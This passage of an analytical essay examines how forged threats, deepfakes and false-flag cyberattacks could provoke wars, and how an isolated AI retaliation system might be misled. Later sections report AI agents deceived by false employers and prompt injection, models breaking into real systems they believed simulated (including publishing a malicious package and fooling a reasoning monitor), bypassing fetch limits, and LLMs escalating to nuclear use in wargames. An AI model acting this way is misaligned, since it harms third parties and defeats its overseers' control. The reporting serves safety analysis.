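Pakistan's rules told staff to verify a call by ringing back on the number they had taken down, which a hoaxer might have supplied. Ringing a number already on file is safer, and asking a third country to make contact is safer still if the forger might control the direct line. Rice provided that third-country contact in 2008, although the forgery briefly seemed more believable when Mukherjee did not answer.

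A decision requires less certainty if it can be reversed. If a wrongful alert does only a tenth as much harm as a justified alert does good, an alert is worthwhile once the probability of war exceeds about 9%, compared with 90% for retaliation in the earlier example. Pakistan could therefore reasonably put its air force on alert even if it thought war was unlikely. One senior official told Dawn that it "was not possible to take any chances". But armed patrols can alarm the other side, and India might have responded with a step that Pakistan could not undo.

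An isolated copy of A's AI system can't call back to check a statement. A could still give it reversible options, but isolation makes them less safe. Traders learned of their mistake within five minutes, whereas a copy with a dead link might keep acting on a forged ultimatum for days. A could partly address this by making each alert expire after a few hours unless the copy received new evidence, so that the copy would correct some mistakes without hearing from anyone.

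C would have strong reason to forge a threat and cut the link at the same time. If Sheikh was the caller, he could not stop Pakistani officials from making their own calls. An attacker who could also block calls between Islamabad, Washington and Delhi would have left Zardari with only the threat and an apparently genuine caller number.

### Statements that nobody checked, or wanted to check

In December 2016, Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, responded to a forged Israeli threat in an AWD News story without checking with Israel. According to a Modern War Institute article, the story said Israel would attack only if Pakistan interfered in Syria. It attributed the threat to Moshe Ya'alon, who had left his post as Israel's defence minister that May, so a quick search would have exposed the forgery. Israel's defence ministry said the report was fictitious. Asif had responded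 only with a tweet, which could be withdrawn, and nothing further happened.

A forgery in Qatar had much longer-lasting effects. In May 2017, hackers broke into the state news agency and published false remarks in which the country's ruler appeared to praise Iran and Hamas. Qatar soon said the remarks were fake, but media in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates kept reporting them. On 5 June those two countries, Bahrain and Egypt cut diplomatic ties with Qatar and closed transport routes to it. The blockade lasted until January 2021. American intelligence officials later told the *Washington Post* that the Emirates had arranged the hack, but the Emirati government denied it.

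If the officials were right, this was not a catalytic attack, because the forger was a party to the quarrel. Qatar's neighbours had old grievances about its foreign policy and its television network, Al Jazeera, and might have acted without the forgery. But the case shows the limit of a call-back. Qatar's denial was prompt, public and authentic, and it made no difference to governments that preferred to believe the forgery or had a use for it. In his Modern War Institute article, Johnson cites research suggesting that people believe a fake mainly because it fits what they already think, and less because they are gullible.

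A's government may have built political grievances into an isolated copy, which has none of its own. A copy that treats B as hostile from the start will give more weight to a forged threat in B's name than to a real denial.

### Synthetic voices and video

The hoaxer of 2008 had to rely on his own voice, and Zardari had met the man he was impersonating only six months before. AI can now imitate the voice of the person being impersonated. In June 2025 someone used an AI imitation of the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, to contact three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress through the messaging app Signal, according to a State Department cable made public in July. American officials said the attempts had failed. A convincing imitation makes it unsafe to identify a caller by voice, but the recipient can still check by calling the real person on his own telephone.

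Synthetic video has already appeared during fighting between nuclear-armed states. India and Pakistan exchanged air and missile strikes for four days in May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. An altered video from that period appeared to show the Pakistani military's spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, admitting that Pakistan had lost two fighter jets. It spread widely online, and several Indian news outlets reported it as genuine. AI supplied only part of the false material. Old footage and video game clips also circulated, often with false captions.

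The video shows that a fake can get past professional newsrooms during a war, but it is much weaker evidence that a fake can start a war. Neither government appears to have based a military decision on it, and both could use radar, pilots and intelligence services to check which aircraft were missing. An admission of losses is also an odd choice for a provocateur, since it is more likely to encourage one side than to frighten it. A forged order to prepare nuclear weapons would be a harder test, and there is no public case of one reaching a government during a crisis.

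Market reactions roughly measure how much a fake image can do by itself. In May 2023 a Twitter account imitating the financial news company Bloomberg posted a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon. The Dow fell by 85 points for a few minutes, a little over half of its fall in 2013. The account carried a blue tick, which Twitter was then selling to subscribers, so the forger did not need to break into anything.

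When statements are easy to forge, genuine ones also become harder to trust. If B's president appears on television to deny an attack, A's government can ask its embassy whether the broadcast is real. An isolated copy that picks up the same broadcast has to consider that C may have faked it.

### The US–China channel for AI incidents

A planned communication channel between the United States and China might help with some of these problems. On 21 September 2026, ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reported an American proposal that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. At a summit days later, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to establish the channel, according to the White House statement cited in ChinaTechNews' *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). It would be similar to the 1963 hotline but narrower in scope.

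The channel could provide a call-back. If American investigators found an AI agent attacking a power company and the evidence pointed to a Chinese laboratory, Washington could ask Beijing whether it knew of the agent. Beijing might reply that thieves had stolen the model, that anyone can download it, or that similar agents are attacking Chinese companies too. The last answer would point towards a third party. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that experts think the two countries could cooperate on shared cybersecurity weaknesses and agreed crisis procedures, despite their rivalry and American accusations that China has stolen AI technology.

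Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel as a plan on 10 November, in a speech covered by EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Bessent said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models. Read literally, that would exclude a forged video or hoax call by a third party that used neither country's technology.

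It is also unclear whether the channel will carry questions as well as warnings. If it carries only warnings, each government will have to interpret the other's silence. An American official who saw signs of a Chinese AI attack and received no alert could conclude that China was innocent, that it had not noticed the problem, or that it was responsible and had chosen to say nothing. If each government could ask questions and had to reply by a deadline, some of that ambiguity would go away. But both would need enough staff to meet the deadline at any hour, because a missed reply in a crisis could cause the same alarm as Mukherjee's unanswered telephone.

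## False-flag cyberattacks and automatic counterattack

A false-flag cyberattack is a real attack, so the attacker only has to mislead the victim about who carried it out, whereas someone who forges a threat has to persuade the victim that an attack is coming. The attacker can route traffic through other people's computers, copy another group's tools or plant false clues in the code. The victim may also blame the wrong country without being deceived, as American investigators did in 1998.

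### Solar Sunrise and the Winter Olympics

In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action over UN weapons inspections in Iraq, the US Department of Defense found that intruders were taking sensitive data from military computer networks. The intrusions came from Abu Dhabi. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) write in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* that the department's investigation, Solar Sunrise, first blamed Iraq, and that the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

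No one disputes the teenagers' role. The strike team is less certain because the claim comes from later accounts, and the team's orders are unclear. Nothing suggests that the teenagers wanted anyone to blame Iraq, but they produced the kind of evidence a catalytic attacker would have wanted, when Washington was ready to believe it. Stolen data, unlike a missile warning, did not force anyone to respond within minutes, so investigators had time to find the real culprits.

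The cyberattack that struck the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, during the opening ceremony was a false flag. According to Baliga and colleagues, American officials said that Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, had used North Korean internet addresses to shift suspicion. North Korea was a plausible suspect because it had earlier hacked Sony Pictures. In March 2018 the security firm Kaspersky reported that the malware contained a forged digital fingerprint pointing to North Korean hackers. In October 2020 the US Justice Department charged six GRU officers over this attack and others. Russia denies involvement, and no court has tried the officers.

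Nobody has confirmed why the attackers chose that disguise. Posing as North Korea would have protected Russia even if nobody punished North Korea. A catalytic attacker would have needed South Korea or the United States to retaliate against North Korea, and neither is known to have done so.

### MonsterMind

An automatic counterattack leaves no time for an investigation like the one that corrected the mistake in 1998. In August 2014 *Wired* published an interview with Edward Snowden, the former contractor who had leaked documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA). He described a programme called MonsterMind, which would recognise the start of a foreign cyberattack from patterns in internet traffic and block it. He said it could also strike back without a human decision. He objected that attackers can fake where an attack comes from. In his example, someone in China makes an attack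 appear Russian, and the United States hits a Russian hospital in response.

The public evidence for MonsterMind is Snowden's account. The NSA has not confirmed that the programme existed, could counterattack or was ever switched on, and no document describing it appears to be public. Snowden's objection doesn't depend on those details, since the Olympics attackers used a similar disguise four years later.

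Misidentifying an attacker is more dangerous when a system strikes back than when it only blocks traffic. Suppose a system responds to 10,000 attacks a day and identifies the source correctly 99% of the time, so that it targets 100 innocent networks a day. If it only blocks traffic, the owners of those networks can complain and get the block lifted. Striking back means attacking those networks, some of which may belong to hospitals or foreign armed forces.

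Retaliation for a cyberattack may also be physical. Baliga and colleagues note that in 2018 the United States allowed for a nuclear response to a devastating non-nuclear attack, including a cyberattack, and gave the head of its Cyber Command more freedom to retaliate with little consultation. In 2019 Israel bombed a building that it said housed Hamas hackers. Baliga and colleagues describe the bombing as apparently the first time a state had answered a cyber threat with direct military force.

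### AI agents that imitate known hacking groups

Investigators often identify hackers by their habits, such as which tools they prefer and the order they use them in. In *Synthetic APTs* (June 2026), Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested whether AI agents could copy those habits. They told the agents to act as one of five groups linked to governments: APT28, APT29 and APT44 from Russia, APT41 from China, or the Lazarus Group from North Korea. They took their descriptions of the groups from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques and the groups that use them.

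In every run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 attacked an AI defender on one of two simulated networks. The defender was either the same model or a much smaller one, and it had 30 minutes to prepare. One network represented a technology company and had about 20 machines. The other came from a military exercise and represented a healthcare provider and a government agency, with about 15 machines behind separate firewalls. Testing each of the five groups against both defenders on both networks took 20 runs.

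The attackers broke into the company network in all ten runs and took over between 2 and 12 machines. In the ten runs on the military network, the defenders won or reached a stalemate, although in one run the attacker seized two machines after the defender's session had ended. The network's layout therefore mattered more than the defender's capability or which group the attacker was imitating.

On the company network, 55% to 80% of the techniques the researchers observed also appeared in the catalogue's entry for the group being imitated. APT29 had the closest match and Lazarus the weakest. Balassone and colleagues conclude that anyone with access to a suitable model could now pass for a government's hackers.

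The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. The researchers did not ask any analysts to identify the attackers, so the experiments don't show that the imitations would fool anyone. The percentages also compare each run only with the entry for the group it imitated. Many groups share techniques, so a run might have matched another group almost as well. All 20 runs opened with the same techniques, and in eight of the ten company runs the attacker took over the defender's own monitoring software, which was not part of any group's profile. None of the agents used custom malware or covered its tracks as the real groups do. At one point the paper calls the agents' footprints too generic to tell one group from another.

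The experiments also used only one attacker model, and several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which supplies AI for cybersecurity. The results are better evidence that AI will make different attackers look alike than that it can convincingly frame a particular party.

Either effect weakens attribution. Suppose A's analysts initially think B and C are equally likely to have carried out an attack. If a set of techniques appears in 80% of B's attacks and only 4% of C's, finding those techniques raises the probability that B is guilty to about 95%. If AI agents let C reproduce them in 60% of its attacks, finding them raises the probability to only about 57%. Analysts who know about the agents can adjust for this, but an isolated copy that lost contact before C acquired the agents would still put the probability at about 95%.

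Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, had already raised the broader danger in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*. They suggest that AI might produce attacks that are very hard to trace, or disinformation that hides the culprit, but they do not claim that this has happened.

### The falling cost of breaking in

An attacker usually has to break into a network before planting false evidence, and breaking in has become much cheaper. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, describes tests on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network's designers had reviewed its security and had not deliberately planted a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its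 Own?* (2026). Its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

AI models have improved rapidly at simulated cyberattacks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 attempts before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Earlier in 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an easier simulated attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The AI Security Institute estimated that this attack would take people 20 hours.

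The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and nobody was defending the network. The result therefore doesn't show that a member of the public could use the model to break into a guarded military system. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still responded to the result by saying that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

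The institute tested intrusion but not framing someone else for it. Cheap intrusion lets groups that could never have afforded a team of experts attempt a catalytic attack, but it also hinders the attacker by giving the victim more suspects, as Cary expected the spread of nuclear weapons to do.

### How one aggressor emboldens the others

Baliga and colleagues built a mathematical model of how a victim should respond when it can't be sure who attacked it. Several suspects might attack, and at most one gets the chance in each round. The victim then receives a signal, such as the location of a server or the style of the code, and decides whether to retaliate and against whom. Retaliating benefits the victim if it punishes the real attacker, but leaves it worse off if it punishes an innocent suspect.

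The victim can make three kinds of error:

- **False alarm:** it thinks there has been an attack when there has not. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI about an apparent Russian attempt to get into its voter database. Hackers working for the Michigan Democratic Party had been running a test.
- **Missed detection:** it overlooks a real attack. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant for more than a year while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, poor engineering or domestic sabotage.
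- **Misidentification:** it notices a real attack but blames the wrong party, as in Solar Sunrise.

The model's central result is that one suspect's aggression encourages the others. If B starts attacking A more often, any new attack is more likely to be B's and less likely to be C's. C can attack with less risk of punishment, so it attacks more often too. C's additional attacks draw some suspicion away from B.

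The spiral eventually stops because suspicion depends on how often the suspects attack compared with one another. If all of them doubled their attacks, each would look at least as guilty as before. The three researchers prove that the model always settles into a single equilibrium, a state in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour.

By the same reasoning, an attacker will, other things being equal, imitate the suspect that attacks most often, whose attacks are easiest to detect and identify, or whose methods are easiest to copy. Being easy to identify makes a suspect useful to imitate because if B's real attacks nearly always leave B's fingerprints, a victim that finds those fingerprints has good reason to blame B. Baliga and colleagues point to Russian hackers who used Iranian tools in the Middle East, and to the long-standing suspicion that outsiders hide behind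 computers in China. That suspicion also helps China plausibly deny its own attacks.

### How better detection can lead to more attacks

A victim with better information does not always deter more attacks. Baliga and colleagues show this with an example in which Iran (A) is the victim and Israel (B) and Saudi Arabia (C) are the suspects.

In an example with 900 rounds, B has a chance to attack in 300, C has a chance in another 300, and nobody does in the rest. A retaliates against a suspect only if it is more than 75% sure that the suspect is guilty. Each suspect attacks only when it would gain more than it risks losing through retaliation. Under these rules, B initially attacks 240 times and C attacks 150 times.

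A misses a third of B's attacks, and the other 160 point to B. It also misses a third of C's attacks. Of the remaining 100, half point to C and half to B. Evidence against C is therefore always right, while evidence against B is right 160 times out of 210, or 76% of the time, which is just enough for A to retaliate.

A now improves its sensors and detects every attack by B, but the 80 attacks it used to miss appear to come from C. The table shows what happens next.

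| Stage | Attacks by B | Attacks by C | Evidence against B is right | Evidence against C is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 240 | 150 | 76% | 100% |
| A catches all of B's attacks | 240 | 150 | 76% | 38% |
| C takes advantage | 240 | 300 | 62% | 56% |
| B takes advantage too | 300 | 300 | 67% | 50% |

A can no longer trust the evidence against C, so it stops retaliating against C, which then attacks at every opportunity. Many of C's extra attacks look like B's, so A loses confidence in its evidence against B as well. A then detects more attacks but punishes none, and it suffers 600 attacks instead of 390.

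Better identification can also make attacks more likely. If A learns to recognise a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use, then signs of a North Korean attack without that code give it more reason to suspect a false alarm, so it hesitates where it would once have retaliated. In the paper's example, the chance of an attack rises from 25% to 33%.

Other improvements always help in the model, such as reducing false alarms or detecting more attacks that the victim can attribute correctly. Missing an attack can even be better than detecting it and suspecting the wrong party. In the example, A was better off before it noticed the 80 attacks that it couldn't attribute.

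### Committing to retaliate in advance

A system that retaliates automatically follows a policy its owner chose beforehand. Baliga and colleagues find that a victim generally benefits from committing to such a policy, because attackers attack less often when they know the victim will retaliate after strong evidence. That doesn't mean the victim should also commit to retaliating after weak evidence.

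Their example has only one possible attacker, so the victim only has to judge whether an attack took place. Suppose the attacker has a chance to attack in 300 out of 600 rounds, and the victim may see weak evidence, strong evidence or none. Without a commitment, the victim retaliates half the time after either weak or strong evidence, and the attacker uses all 300 chances. The best commitment is to retaliate three-quarters of the time after strong evidence and never after weak evidence, which reduces the number of attacks to 150.

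This success makes weak evidence less reliable. Before the commitment, 100 of the 200 weak signals come from real attacks. Afterwards only 50 do, because there are fewer attacks and more quiet rounds that can produce a false alarm. A retaliator that kept responding to weak signals would be wrong 75% of the time. An isolated copy could make this mistake if its estimates came from a period when attacks were more common.

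### When the attacker wants the wrong country punished

In the 2020 model, attackers don't care what happens to anyone else. If A wrongly punishes B for C's attack, C benefits only by escaping punishment. This reasonably describes a thief or a spy, but a catalytic attacker wants A to punish B. Baliga described this motive in Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), while discussing an earlier version of the paper. He said that anyone hoping to start a war between the United States and China had every reason to carry out "a hack that looks like China did it".

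The motive is easy to add. In the original model, the cost of being punished is set at 1, so C attacks if

*gain from the attack* > *added chance that A punishes C*

Let *s* be what C gains when A punishes B. C now attacks if

*gain from the attack* + *s* × *added chance that A punishes B* > *added chance that A punishes C*

In the two-suspect example, before A improves its sensors, half of C's opportunities offer a direct gain of only 0.25. A has a one-third chance of identifying and punishing C, which gives C an expected loss of 0.33, so C would not attack for the direct gain alone. But there is also a one-third chance that the evidence will point to B, which is worth *s* to C. If *s* is 0.5, the attack is worth about 0.42 in total, more than the expected loss, so C attacks at every opportunity.

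What happens next depends on whether A knows about C's motive.

| Situation | Attacks by B | Attacks by C | Evidence against B is right | Times A wrongly punishes B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C doesn't care about B | 240 | 150 | 76% | 50 |
| C wants B punished and A doesn't know | 240 | 300 | 62% | 100 |
| C wants B punished and A knows | 300 | 200 | 75% | 33 |

If A doesn't know, it goes on retaliating whenever the evidence points to B, and the number of wrongful punishments doubles. If A does know, it can't keep that policy, because C would exploit it at every chance. A also can't stop retaliating against B altogether, because C would then have less reason to attack, and the evidence against B would become reliable enough to act on again. In equilibrium, A retaliates about half the time when the evidence points to B. That reduces wrongful punishments, but B takes advantage of A's caution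 and attacks more often.

The added motive overturns some of the original model's conclusions. In the original model, a victim always suffers fewer attacks if it becomes readier to retaliate or acquires a more destructive weapon. With the added motive, a threat to punish B still discourages B from attacking, but it also gives C a reason to attack. A more destructive weapon may make matters worse because it increases the damage C can get A to do to B.

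C also needs A to notice the attack and be confident that B is responsible, whereas a thief succeeds if the victim notices nothing or can't decide whom to blame. C will therefore imitate B, even if imitating another country would hide C better. Refusing to retaliate on ambiguous evidence works especially well against C for this reason, although it does nothing to stop a thief.

An isolated copy is at particular risk of ending up in the table's middle row. A could program it to hold back sometimes, but only if A had thought of C before the link went down. If C's motive became clear later, A would have no way to tell the copy.

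The 2020 model also assumes that A has a complete list of suspects. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) studies a different decision, whether to strike a nearby agent when nobody can be sure who else is there. In one example, the agent is a known aggressor and striking looks sensible if no one else intervenes. Over two later rounds, striking is guaranteed to remain the better choice only if an unseen agent has at most about a 45% chance of acting. Over two hundred rounds, that limit falls to about 4%. The model is abstract and its figures don't transfer to cyberattacks, but it shows that a confident case for striking can weaken quickly when the list of actors may be incomplete.

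### When blame pays, and how a third party can exploit it

*Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) models when it is worth blaming a suspect for an attack. In the model, blame can mean a public accusation or a counterattack, and it works only if the suspect is vulnerable, meaning that the victim can hurt it. Blaming a suspect that isn't vulnerable makes the victim look weak or invites further retaliation. Doing nothing can also harm the victim, for example when the public demands a response.

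Let *b* be the gain from blaming a vulnerable suspect, *c* the cost of blaming one that isn't vulnerable, and *n* the cost of doing nothing. A victim that doesn't know whether the suspect is vulnerable should blame it if the probability that it is vulnerable exceeds

(*c* − *n*) / (*b* + *c*)

This formula follows from the paper's payoffs, although the paper's conclusion prints a slightly different one. If doing nothing carries no penalty, the formula has the same form as the basic retaliation threshold, and with *b* = 1 and *c* = 9 the threshold is 90%. If the penalty for doing nothing is 4, the threshold drops to 50%. C could exploit this by making its attack as public and humiliating as possible, so that A's leaders feel they have to respond.

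The probability in this formula is about whether A can hurt B. A may be certain of that and still be wrong about whether B attacked, so a copy that relied only on the threshold could strike an innocent country because that country was an easy target.

Edwards and colleagues use the model to work out when a mischievous third party, C, or an accident can break a peace between two rivals, A and B. In the third-party case, C attacks A, and A believes B did it. For A to strike B, A's confidence must be above the threshold, or A must know that blaming B will benefit A. Peace then breaks down if B finds it worthwhile to attack A in return. The paper gives these conditions but doesn't estimate how often they occur together. It also leaves out cases in which A knows that B is innocent and blames it anyway, as governments sometimes do when an accusation is useful.

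Baliga and colleagues suggest that misattribution could stop the chain at the second step, because B may not know whom to strike after an anonymous counterattack. That protection disappears if A announces its retaliation, which it has good reason to do if it wants to deter future attacks.

Edwards and colleagues think that peace would be more stable if both rivals improved their ability to attribute attacks. A country that expects to be attacked and can't identify its attackers might decide it has little to lose by attacking first. Their conclusion is more optimistic than the 2020 result, partly because their model has only one suspect. With several suspects, better information about one can make the evidence about another less clear.

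Some governments avoid the problem by holding a country responsible for anything launched from its territory. After Islamic Jihad fired rockets from Gaza in 2008, Israel warned that it would hold Hamas accountable because Hamas controlled the area. This gave Hamas a reason to restrain Islamic Jihad, and Edwards and colleagues say it has usually done so. Others have proposed the same rule for cyberattacks, but it would make it easier for C to trigger retaliation against B. Hamas could watch for people with rockets, whereas few governments could find every computer that a foreign hacker has taken over. If A always punished the country where an attack appeared to originate, C would only need to use a computer in B, without imitating B's hackers.

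### Provocateurs who need no disguise

A third party can also start a conflict when everyone knows who it is and what it wants, as Baliga and Sjöström (2012) show in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*. One of their examples is Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in Jerusalem in September 2000, which helped spark the second Palestinian uprising. They also argue that militants backed by Pakistan's intelligence agency have provoked India because conflict between the two countries takes the pressure off extremists.

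In their model, two rivals choose between an aggressive action and a peaceful one, and neither knows how reluctant the other is to fight. Before they choose, a third player sends a public message. In the case relevant here, the third player is a provocateur who wants one rival to be aggressive. The message contains no threat or false evidence, and the provocateur gives up nothing by sending it. It can still change what both rivals do, provided each is more inclined to be aggressive when it expects aggression from the other.

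Suppose a country always loses 4 points by making an aggressive move, but also gains 2 if the move catches a peaceful rival off guard. If the country is peaceful and its rival is aggressive, it loses 6. When the rival will be aggressive with probability *p*, the expected payoff is 2 × (1 − *p*) − 4 for an aggressive move and −6 × *p* for a peaceful one, so aggression is better once *p* exceeds 50%. A provocation that makes each side think the other is more than 50% likely to be aggressive can make both aggressive, even though both would have preferred peace.

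If catching a rival off guard instead gains 6 and being caught costs only 2, aggression is better when *p* is below 50%, because the main temptation is to exploit a rival that will not fight back. A provocation that makes one side more aggressive then leads the other to back down, and a provocateur can no longer use a public message to manipulate them. Provocation works between rivals that fear being caught unprepared, such as two countries with vulnerable missiles.

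The provocateur can do harm even when it stays silent. In the model, it provokes only when it knows that its target is a wavering moderate, so the other side can infer from silence that the target is not one. The other side then becomes somewhat more aggressive too. Both rivals would be better off without the provocateur. They might agree to ignore it, but each may doubt that the other would keep the agreement, and a country that doesn't react may look weak.

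A's isolated copy could start a war even if it made no mistake about authentication or attribution. C could openly attack B and claim that A had encouraged it. The copy might correctly conclude that C was responsible and still expect B to strike A out of fear. If its orders allowed it to strike first when an attack seemed imminent, it could then attack B. A could prevent this by authorizing the copy to respond only to an attack that had already happened, and by hiding the copy well enough that it would survive one.

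## AI agents that act on forged or misleading inputs

People mislead AI agents in two main ways. One is prompt injection, hiding instructions in material that an agent reads while it works. The other is lying to the agent about who it works for or what is going on.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of prompt injection in which an attacker plants instructions in a data source that many trading programs read, causing them to push up the price of particular shares. An isolated copy that listened to foreign broadcasts for news of an attack could likewise take in words written by C. A wants the copy to treat those words only as evidence. If the copy treats any of them as orders, C has bypassed the encryption that protects A's real orders.

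According to Futurism's *You're a Red Teamer, Claude*, hackers told Claude that it worked for a legitimate cybersecurity firm and was taking part in defensive testing. They also split their attacks into small, innocent-looking tasks so that Claude never had the full context. A copy of Claude that required a digital signature could have exposed the false employer, but the signature would not have supplied the missing context, since each task may be harmless by itself.

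### Agents told that the real world was a simulation

In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model attacks a target machine to find hidden information. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

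The models were in much the same position as a copy that has received a false report from a source it trusts, although nobody meant to deceive them. They worked for 10 to 34 hours while evidence against the report built up.

Claude Mythos 5 kept writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, and it published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and decided it was a complete replica. It eventually realized its mistake and stopped, but it usually carried on when the researchers reran the episode. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but then assumed the company was part of the exercise because it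 had the same name as the fictional target.

In July, Anthropic said that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let them continue. Two experiments on Mythos 5 support the new view. In one, researchers restarted the model partway through the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model mentioned possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In the other, researchers showed fresh instances of the same model each piece of evidence by itself, without the task. Those instances were much more likely to recognise that a system was real.

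The second experiment matters most for a retaliator, because the same model judged the same evidence differently depending on whether it had a job to finish. A's copy would also have a job, and would probably have been told that B's attack will begin by cutting the link. When C cuts the link, the copy may treat every doubtful signal as the next stage of B's attack. A could reduce the risk by having a second instance, with no job to finish, judge the evidence.

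The second instance would need to see the raw evidence rather than the first instance's account of it. Anthropic found that an automated monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning would have missed the incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated.

In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 about 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% may overstate how often they would do it in reality. All the models in the original incidents ran without their usual cyber safeguards. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so some models respond to evidence that an attack is unauthorised.

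### Telling a test from an attack

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published a month later, describes Claude running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, accessing data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on what it could fetch. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the practical effects were minimal and considers the behaviour much less serious than the earlier break-ins. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

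The October cases show that a test can affect the real world. They are weaker evidence than the September assessment that a model confuses the two, because a model can bypass a restriction even when it correctly identifies the website as real.

Models can also recognise when they are being tested, which makes the results less reliable. Willison (2025) quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, the document in which its developer describes how the model behaved before release. The developer tried to get the model to commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes, and in all three scenarios the model often said that it was being tested. The developer did not publish the full results because it did not trust them to show how the model would act in a real situation of that kind.

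A has to test its copies on simulated attacks because it can't wait for real ones. If it runs 1,000 convincing simulations for every real attack it expects, a copy that can't tell them apart has good reason to treat any apparent attack as 99.9% likely to be a drill. The copy will then act as it does in drills, which could mean handling C's forgery carelessly because it thinks nothing is at stake, or holding fire when B attacks.

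A could mark its drills with a secret signal, but it would then learn little from them about what the copy would do without the mark. B would also have a reason to forge the mark and attack under cover of a drill. It is safer for A to disconnect the weapons during tests, leave the drills unmarked and train the copy to treat every alarm as real. Whether the copy thinks it is in a test then matters less, although A still has to make the simulations realistic enough that the copy can't tell them from real attacks.

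### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied how models behave towards a rival when both have nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union in the early Cold War. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

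On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once, and the 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games, and at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76%. The one game without tactical use was GPT-5.2 against itself, which ran for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and a rule that simulated accidents twice raised a lesser choice by GPT-5.2 to that level. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, and opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

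Deadlines seem to have changed GPT-5.2's behavior a lot. It lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models and rarely used nuclear weapons in open-ended play. It used them in every game with a deadline and won six out of eight. Payne notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may explain part of the change. If the effect is real, C could produce it with a forged ultimatum. A might also produce it by accident, since a heartbeat timeout is a deadline too.

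The accident rule comes closest to a catalytic attack. Nuclear-level moves had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming more aggressive, and only the side that had made the move knew that this was unintended. An accident occurred in 86% of the games. Some models planned to exploit the fear their accidents caused, although the 1971 accidents agreement requires a side to explain such a mistake to its rival. GPT-5.2 wrote that its accident might convince the other side that it was willing to escalate unpredictably, and Gemini made a similar calculation in another game. If B's government reasoned like this after C had framed it, it might not hurry to deny the attack.

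The results are poor evidence of what a real system would do. The rules favoured escalation, because the side that acted more aggressively generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game. The instructions described one leader as a risk-taker with a taste for dramatic gestures. No lives were at stake, and the models may well have identified the scenario as a game. Payne also says that 21 games are too few to establish every finding and that newer models may behave differently.

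In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Leo Keay argues that abstract scenarios offer limited insight into real escalation. Keay has run more detailed simulations of a possible war over Taiwan. In these, sides usually used nuclear weapons when they were about to lose a conventional war, and that use tended to stay limited. Exercises with human players had similar results.

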